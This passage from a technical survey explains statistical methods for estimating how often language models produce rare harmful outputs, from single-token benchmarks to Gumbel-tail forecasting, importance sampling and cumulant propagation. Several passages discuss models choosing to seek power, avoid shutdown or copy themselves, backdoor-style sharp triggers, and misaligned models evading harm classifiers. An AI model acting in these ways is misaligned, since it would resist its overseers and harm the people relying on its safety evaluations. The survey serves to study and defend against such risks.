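| α = 1.5 | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5 | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The reversal happens because the two methods make different kinds of errors. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its errors vary more from token to token, and a few severe underestimates dominate its average at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, so it avoids these penalties. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic risks may prefer estimates that err on the high side, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

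The very large penalties for ITGIS and MHIS come mainly from estimates of zero. At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero for a one-in-100,000 token has a penalty of about 3,400, compared with about 30 for a one-in-a-billion token. A larger ε would reduce both penalties. The table is good evidence that the searches often fail, but it cannot show precisely how much worse they are than the other methods.

The formula also gives the penalty for a constant guess made without looking at the model. Answering "one in ten million" for every token would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the penalty at α = 1.5 would be at most 16.2, which is lower than every method's average in the table. At α = 2, always answering "one in 100,000" would have a penalty of at most 8.2. Only QLD on the one-layer model has an average below 8.2, and the constant answer's average would also be below 8.2, because only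 the rarest tokens would incur that penalty.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the constant answers depend on the range of probabilities, which Wu and Hilton chose with the help of the true answers. A user with a new model would not know that range. But the comparison does show how inaccurate the raw estimates are. They are often wrong by several orders of magnitude, although they do contain information, since the calibrated versions beat the best constant answer in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

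GA-AMLS has its clearest advantage on the rarest tokens. For tokens more common than about one in two million, QLD had the lower symmetric penalty on the two-layer and four-layer models. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens whose true probabilities were estimated from only a few occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every case at α = 1.5, but it still did when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

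The methods compared also used different amounts of computation. For the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds with GA-AMLS, 132 with MHIS, 72 with ITGIS and 1.3 with QLD. GA-AMLS used more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. If ITGIS used the benchmark's full budget of 65,536 runs, one GA-AMLS estimate took as much arithmetic as more than seven million ordinary runs. That many runs would produce a one-in-a-million token about seven times on average.

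Naive sampling can also reuse the same runs for every token, whereas GA-AMLS must start again for each. Using GA-AMLS to estimate the probabilities of all 256 tokens for one distribution would take as much arithmetic as about two billion ordinary runs, almost half the number that Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. GA-AMLS should compare better with naive sampling on larger models, because each of its moves repeats only the model's final calculation, however many layers come before it.

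### One known token in random text

A single rare token is a much simpler event than the failures that motivate the benchmark. Developers worried about one particular token could block it with a filter without knowing its probability. ARC acknowledges this and says the behaviours of real concern probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. Estimating the probability that a whole answer is harmful is a different problem, because many answers can be harmful and the model's sampling adds randomness.

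In principle, low-probability estimation applies to any event that a program can recognise. ARC gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether a piece of code contains bugs and counting a "yes" as the event. But QLD in its current form relies on a single matrix multiplication between the activation and the outcome. A second model that reads the whole output would replace that multiplication with a long, complicated computation, so neither the interval trick nor the search for the shortest vector would apply directly.

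The input distributions are also unrealistic. ITGIS can only be defined for inputs whose tokens are independent, and independence also makes MHIS much easier to run. ARC suggests using another language model to generate the inputs. QLD only needs samples, so it would work on such inputs without changes, but nobody has shown that its errors would stay the same. Parulekar and Liu caution that all their evidence comes from models with one to four layers, and they describe GA-AMLS as a diagnostic tool, not a way to certify a model as safe.

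The researchers could judge the methods only because they could find the true answers, which required models small enough to run billions of times and events common enough to appear in those runs. This check would not be possible for a large model, or for an event with a probability of one in a trillion. A user could still test a method on more common events, but would have to assume that its accuracy carries over to the rare ones.

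## Estimating the chance of a harmful answer

In the single-token benchmark, only the input was random. Ordinarily the model also samples its tokens at random, so it can refuse the same request thousands of times and then give one harmful answer. Several research groups therefore keep the request fixed and estimate how often the model's sampling produces a harmful answer.

### Forecasting from a thousand queries

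*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. A developer may test a thousand queries while users send billions, so the developer needs to know how high this probability gets among untested queries.

Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(1,000) is then the level that the top 0.1% of queries reach, and roughly what we would expect from the worst of a thousand queries. With a thousand test queries, we can estimate Q(n) directly up to about n = 1,000, but we have to extrapolate for larger n.

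Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a level falls in a straight line as the level rises. They apply it to a transformed probability, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which gives

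ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b, where ψ(n) = −ln(−ln Q(n)).

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when n rises tenfold, so if the line continues, the threshold will be 10⁻² for the top 0.01% and 10⁻¹ for the top 0.001%. A developer who saw no harmful answer in a thousand queries could then forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer about one time in ten.

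If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, no single query is dangerous, but the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once.

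For the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. In a second set of experiments, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

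The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make a harmful keyword likely | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
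| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Fitting only the tail is clearly better than fitting the whole distribution. But its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the errors vary widely. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so most of their errors were on the cautious side.

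Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be computed from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Many other sentences would be equally harmful. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half of the time. The quantiles followed a straight line for many substances but not all.

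The largest deployment they simulated had 500,000 queries, drawn with repeats from the 100,000 they had generated. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. The slope was fitted to only ten points, and any error in it makes the forecast less accurate the further the line is extended.

### Four ways to reach rarer answers

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query. Measuring these probabilities directly takes a lot of compute, since 10,000 answers to each of a thousand queries make ten million answers. Four papers from 2026 propose ways to measure them with fewer samples.

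Three of them apply importance sampling to whole answers instead of inputs. The correction factor for an answer is its original probability divided by its probability under the changed distribution.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They mix its token probabilities with those of the original so that no answer becomes impossible. They can also let the original model take over partway through an answer, and the correction stops changing from that point. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests to reduce the variance of the estimates, then use the same settings for all the requests.

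They first showed why a single answer per request is a poor test. They took 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak text, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five open models.

| Model | Harmful when always taking the likeliest token | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
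| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 1,000 samples from the modified model, Angell and colleagues mostly reproduced the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, with 500 enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They could not check much smaller probabilities, because 10⁻⁴ already corresponds to a single harmful answer in 10,000 samples, for which the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. They excluded requests with no harmful answer from the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiments don't show whether those are right.

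Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go much further into the tail. They train a copy of the model to make the event more common, with a penalty for departing from the original token probabilities. The penalty rises when the correction factors vary too much from sample to sample. Their analysis splits the relative variance of a single sample into two parts:

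relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

Here r is the probability of the event under the modified model. The second term is zero if the modified model makes every route to the event more likely by the same factor, and it grows if the model neglects some routes. Suppose an event has two equally likely routes, and the modified model produces the event half of the time but takes the second route in one of every thousand such cases. Then χ² is about 249, and an accurate estimate needs 500 times as many samples as it would if the model favoured both routes equally. Most batches of 128 samples would contain no example of the second route, so their correction factors would look even. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the observed factors cannot rule out a missing route.

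They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 319 events. In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events have reliable reference values down to 10⁻⁹ because the model outputs the token's exact probability at every step. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every run, even if the token never appears.

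For 50-token outputs of GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the training, the method used about 950 times less computation. The reduction was much smaller when the event required three tokens. For the rarest such events, with probabilities of a few in a million, it was 35-fold if the tokens had to come in a fixed order and 11-fold if any order counted. For three-token events with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, the training made the method slower than plain sampling.

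In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, sample from a tilted distribution without training a second model. They give each text x a score φ(x) and sample texts in proportion to p(x)·e^(−λφ(x)) using a Markov chain. Each step of the chain cuts the current text at some point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result. They run the chain at ten strengths of tilt in each direction and combine all the samples into one estimate of the original distribution. The method needs only the model's completions, so outsiders without access to the weights could in principle use it.

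They applied it to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With the same budget of about 420 million tokens, direct sampling produced few or no examples in the tails, while the tilted samples gave estimates for events orders of magnitude rarer. But some of these estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the length of the chains. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are likely the right order of magnitude.

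The fourth method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel and pause at several checkpoints to choose which partial answers to continue more times. Unlike the multilevel splitting described earlier, this method keeps samples from every group, including unpromising ones.

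Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look promising. The method copies the ten until there are 500 and thins the other 990 to 500. The promising group keeps its total weight of 1%, so each member now has a weight of 0.00002. If five of them end in a harmful answer and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the partial answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

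| Method | Models | Rarest event with an independent reference | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distributions | TinyStories-8M | Within reach of 4.2 million direct samples | No single figure; narrower error bars in the tails at equal cost |
| Modified model, tuned | Five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Modified model, trained | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computation for single tokens, at most 35 times for three |
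| Reallocated continuations | TinyStories-33M, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | About 10⁻⁵ | About twice as efficient at best |

These savings were measured on different events, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues ran the method of Angell and colleagues on a task where TinyStories-33M writes a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The spread of the results implies that this method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also report relative errors as small as 1% for their own method, but the reference value corresponds to 13 toxic stories in about a million, so it has a standard error of about 28%. The differences in relative error between the best methods are therefore weak evidence of which is more accurate.

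### The ideal guide already contains the answer

All these methods need a way to tell which texts are closer to the event. If answers are scored only as harmful or not, almost every sampled answer scores zero, which gives no guidance on what to try next.

For any partial answer, the theoretically ideal guide is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If we knew this value for every partial answer, we could steer straight towards harmful answers. But each value is the average of the values for all one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities, and each of those depends on further extensions. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens. Computing the ideal guide would also require solving the original problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, its value before the first token is the probability we want to estimate.

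Training another model to approximate the guide has the same difficulty, because an event with a probability of one in a billion provides, on average, one positive example per billion ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful answers to tune their modified model. Collecting them is practical when the probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴, but not when it is 10⁻⁹.

Each method therefore relies on a substitute. Dorman and colleagues chose scores that vary smoothly, such as readability, and say that properties that are nearly always zero first need a smooth proxy. When Yang and colleagues ran that method on their token events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Their own method used a guide that is available at every step and closely related to the event, the log probability of the target token. The savings of over 800 times thus come from tests with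 a very good guide, on events that the reference method can already measure without importance sampling.

The toxic stories show how much the guide matters, because Liu and colleagues changed only the grouping. With random groups, the method was 0.18 times as efficient as plain sampling and returned zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it 0.38 times as efficient, since it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words. The best version grouped partial stories by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later. It was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling and returned zero in 3% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84%. Parulekar and Liu saw estimates fall to zero in a similar way when searches for single tokens had too little guidance.

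For more complex events, Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search by a necessary condition. For example, to destroy a database, an agent might have to gain extra permissions and then issue a delete command. Steering the search towards delete commands would produce many harmless attempts, but these only waste samples. A guide that misses part of the event is worse, because the search then samples the missed routes too rarely. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, a guide based on delete commands might miss most of the risk.

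None of the four papers tests an agent. Angell and colleagues write out a version of their estimate for conversations, which needs a simulated user, but leave it to future work. Length is also an obstacle, because small differences per token multiply, as they do under distribution shift. A 1% difference per token produces a correction factor of about 10⁴³ after 10,000 tokens, a length an agent run can easily reach.

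### Errors of the harm classifier

These estimates, like the earlier intervals for whole conversations, measure how often a classifier flags an answer as harmful, unless the event is defined by particular tokens or a formula. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p, and the classifier misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, it flags an answer with probability p(1 − m) + f(1 − p). A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is negligible for a common behaviour, but it makes the estimate about a hundred times too high for a behaviour with a probability of one in a million.

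False alarms by the classifier can distort the experiment with 10,000 answers per request. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The rate can't have been that high for Olmo, which had a flagged answer for only 17.9% of requests. But it may differ between models, and the table alone doesn't show whether rare flagged answers were harmful or mistakes by the classifier.

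Methods that search for flagged answers also find the classifier's mistakes. Dorman and colleagues were looking for text that is hard to read, using a readability formula that counts long words as difficult. Many of the extreme examples were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which gets a very high score but isn't difficult prose. In a safety test, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged answers and lower the estimate to account for the harmless ones. Reading them would not reveal harmful answers that the classifier missed, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that evades detection.

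The definition of harm can also change after sampling. Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after lowering the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Their method's estimates differed from the new reference by 1% to 14%. Two methods that sample from a changed distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

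### Unseen queries and sharp triggers

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

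They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easy test of forecasting because the second set is little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both. The result does not show that the method could predict the risk from a kind of request the developer had not thought of.

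Jones and colleagues extrapolate much further, but they too draw the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new ways. Importance sampling cannot correct for these changes, because it makes the estimate for each query more precise without changing which queries are tested.

Extrapolation also requires the tail beyond the data to continue the pattern within it. This is plausible if many small differences in wording each make a harmful answer somewhat more or less likely, as the rewordings seem to do. The assumption fails when a behaviour has a sharp trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability 10⁻¹² on ordinary queries but always misbehaves when a query contains a particular phrase, which occurs in one query in a million. A test set of a thousand queries has a 99.9% chance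 of not containing the phrase. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would then all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would not account for the phrase, which would appear in about ten of every ten million real queries.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and update the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help with a gradually rising risk and reduce the problem of unrepresentative test queries. But with the trigger phrase, the highest probability would stay near 10⁻¹² until a query contained the phrase, and by then the model would already have misbehaved.

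## Estimating a random network's average output without running it

Nearly all the estimates for rare tokens and harmful answers start with sample runs of the model. ARC wants to replace these runs with a calculation on the weights that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. In 2025 ARC stated this goal as a conjecture about all models, the matching sampling principle. In 2026 its researchers proved that such a calculation beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, the state in which networks begin training.

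### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a model M, with parameters θ, that turns a random bit string x into a number. If M includes a catastrophe detector, the number can be 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, so its average over x is the failure probability. M can also include a generator that turns the random bits into realistic inputs.

If we estimate this average from 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs, and if the output is 0 or 1, the typical error is at most half a percentage point.

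According to the principle, every model design has an estimator G that does as well as this without sampling. G receives θ, ε and some advice π, a description of the model's structure. For every θ there must be advice with which G meets three conditions at every ε:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of M.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output.
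- Its estimate is mechanistic, so it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The advice can be at most a constant multiple of θ in length. ARC reasons that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its description has room for. People don't need to understand the advice, as long as G can use it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement. As a rough test, ARC asks whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom inputs.

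To illustrate why the principle might hold, ARC considers a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 for about 49% of inputs. A calculation that treats its gates as independent gives 50%, and sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something must explain it. Several gates may share an input, in which case the advice can describe the resulting correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 502 of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The advice can then identify those bits, and G can run the circuit on all 1,024 settings. The result is exact, whereas 1,024 random runs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

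With time for only 512 runs, G could check half of the settings and assume 50% for the rest. Its typical error would be 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Because averages can depend on irregular details like these, ARC claims only that an estimator can match sampling in every case, but it expects far better results where there is more structure. For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million runs would be enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives the probability of catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

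### Why the advice cannot simply contain the answer

This version of the principle has a loophole, because the advice could consist of the average itself. ARC therefore gives the model a second input, a random context c. G must now estimate the average over x for whatever context it receives, and the error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. The advice has to be the same for every context. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to list, so the advice has to help G work them out.

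The condition limits only the average error over contexts. ARC could not require accuracy for every context, because c might be a complicated program that M runs on x, and the advice contains nothing about that program.

The advice must also be practical to find. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle addresses this by using the process that produced the parameters. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters, where s determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice and takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. The error condition then also averages over seeds. In practice, E would follow the training process and update the advice as the weights change. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers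 a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

G does not have to check that the advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random models and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record this as it happens, but there may be no short way to prove it from the weights. To make up for unverifiable advice, G's running time would have to be multiplied by the number of parameters, which ARC doubts is practical. Trusting the advice seems reasonable if the developer produces it during training, but an outsider who receives only the finished model has no guarantee.

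### Programs with a time limit

The principle is especially strong if M is a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program. The parameters θ are then the code of that other program, and ARC stops every run after a million steps. A single estimator would have to estimate the average output of every such program, given suitable advice. Such an estimator would also establish the principle for all other designs, because a universal machine can simulate them.

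The step limit avoids the halting problem, and computational irreducibility is no obstacle either, because the principle doesn't imply that any individual run can be shortened. If a program ignores x, its output has no variance once c is fixed, so G's estimate has to be exact. G can get this exact value by running the program once, which the time limit always allows. The principle is only that an average over many values of x need not take longer to work out than to sample.

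ARC also considers a version without advice, in which the context c is a random program. G then has to find any structure on its own. Given enough time, it could run the program on every x and calculate the average exactly. The claim is bold because it requires G's error to shrink as fast as sampling error long before then.

### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC began with a problem that has no parameters and therefore needs no advice. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that another random vector x has a dot product of at least zero with each of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros.

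x is on the positive side of each vector half of the time, so treating the k vectors as independent gives a probability of 2⁻ᵏ that x is on the positive side of all of them. This estimate ignores the angles between the vectors. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, it gives 1/4, but the true probability is 1/3.

ARC's algorithm multiplies the k conditions together one at a time. Each condition is a function of x that equals 1 on the positive side and 0 on the other. After each multiplication, the algorithm replaces the product with the polynomial of limited degree that approximates it with the smallest mean squared error. It then calculates the last polynomial's average exactly. In the example with two vectors, even a polynomial of degree one raises the estimate from 25% to 33.0%.

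The highest degree is the largest d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². A polynomial of degree d in n variables has on the order of nᵈ coefficients, so this choice keeps their number within the time allowed. With 1,000 dimensions and time for a million samples, the algorithm can use quadratic polynomials. Fitting the polynomials directly would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing them in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are convenient for Gaussian variables.

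The same approach works for other averages of products of random functions, if the functions have suitable symmetries. ARC has used it to estimate how often a random assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT logic puzzle, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. The permanent is calculated like the determinant, except that every term is added instead of some being subtracted. ARC has no general solution when the vectors tend to point in some directions more than others, or when a learning algorithm has chosen them.

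### Tracking a distribution through a network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a feed-forward network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a non-linear function f, such as ReLU, to each result. With L hidden layers, it computes

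M(x) = W₍L+1₎ f(W_L … f(W₂ f(W₁x)) …).

Every layer has n neurons, where n is called the width. The weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common way to initialise a ReLU network. The inputs are n independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output over these inputs. Averaging over all possible weights as well would give zero by symmetry.

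The algorithm never passes an individual input through the network. It describes the distribution of each layer's activations by their cumulants and works out how each layer changes them. The first-order cumulants are the means, written κ(X), and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. They are related to ordinary averages by

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

A third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that remains after subtracting the contributions of the means and covariances, and higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. A cumulant is also zero if its variables fall into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting unknown cumulants to zero is therefore a form of the presumption of independence.

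A very small network illustrates how the cumulants help. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian number, two hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a neuron in the next layer adds them and applies another ReLU. The sum is always |x|, so the true average output is 0.798. To estimate this average without using the fact that the sum is |x|, we can treat the sum as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimated average after the ReLU is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t.

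Each of the two hidden neurons has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If they were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.682. But one neuron is always zero when the other is positive, which gives them a covariance of −0.159 and lowers the variance of the sum to 0.363. The sum also can't be negative and has a long tail on the right, and the third-order cumulants measure this skew.

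| What we track | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.871 |
| Also the covariance | 0.824 |
| Also the third-order cumulants | 0.802 |
| (True average) | 0.798 |

### The algorithm layer by layer

This method is called cumulant propagation. For a full network, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input. Each variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
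3. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, update the cumulants exactly. A cumulant of weighted sums is the corresponding weighted sum of cumulants.
4. At each non-linear function, update the cumulants approximately.
5. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

The approximation in step 4 relies on a Hermite expansion, which writes the function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution. For a standard Gaussian z, the expansion of ReLU begins

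max(0, z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

Truncating the expansion at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. A polynomial involves only sums and products, whose cumulants follow exact rules. The algorithm recalculates the coefficients for other means and variances.

It is less obvious which terms to leave out. For two Gaussian neurons Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the covariance after the non-linear function is

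Cov[f(Zᵢ), f(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) aₖ bₖ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

where the sum starts at k = 1, and aₖ and bₖ are the Hermite coefficients of f for the two neurons. The covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256. Its third power is then about 1/4,096, so the later terms hardly matter. But if i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is a variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Cutting off the sum then causes an error that no increase in width removes.

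Wu and colleagues solve this by applying the Hermite expansion to powers of f as well as to f. For K = 2, this gives exact variances for Gaussian neurons and approximates only the covariances between different neurons. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order, such as the sum of all the variances when K = 1. In an experiment without these adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider.

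The computation needed grows quickly at higher orders. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 ordered pairs, 16.8 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four. For K of three or more, a "factorized" version of the method writes the highest-order table as a combination of smaller ones. It gives the same answer with about n times less computation, although the amount of computation grows faster with depth.

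### What the theorem guarantees

With a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs multiplies by matrices with n² entries. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation can reach an error of this order in time O(n²/ε²), meaning at most a constant multiple of n²/ε² when n is large. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized version needs only O(n/ε²).

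For a width of 1,000 and a mean squared error of one in a million, sampling would take a million runs, each with a million multiplications per layer, or about 10¹² per layer in total. The corresponding figure for the factorized algorithm is 10⁹ times a constant. The theorem gives no value for this constant, which depends on the number of layers and on K.

The guarantee requires that the number of layers stay fixed as the width grows, and that ε not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, though the researchers believe they could extend it. The guarantee applies to the average error over random choices of weights. The error for one particular network could be much larger, and the algorithm doesn't indicate when this happens or provide anything like a confidence interval for that network.

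The researchers also conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. This bound is small only when the number of layers, L, is small compared with the width, n.

### Results for networks of width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. To measure the algorithms' errors, they estimated the true averages from about 17 billion (2³⁴) random inputs. At width 256, the algorithms' advantage over sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations depended strongly on depth.

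| Hidden layers | Mean squared error of the factorized versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | Around 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | Around 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tested |

They also tested a form of sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, but its error was lower than ordinary sampling's by a factor of only 1 to 10. The algorithms gave similar results with two other activation functions. As predicted, their mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough, but for narrow networks a higher K sometimes made the estimates worse.

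These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues created rare events in networks with four hidden layers by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. With K = 3, their algorithm used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling with that many runs is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695.

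The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. It remained better than sampling and three other baselines down to about two in 100 million. Unlike QLD, it needs no sampled activations.

This is the clearest success so far at estimating the probability of a rare event from the weights alone, but the experiments included nothing resembling a backdoor. In a wide random network, a neuron's input is the sum of many small, weakly related contributions, so its distribution is close to Gaussian, and the algorithm has to calculate how far a fairly regular tail extends. A backdoor would create an irregular event far out in that tail.

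### Networks that have been trained

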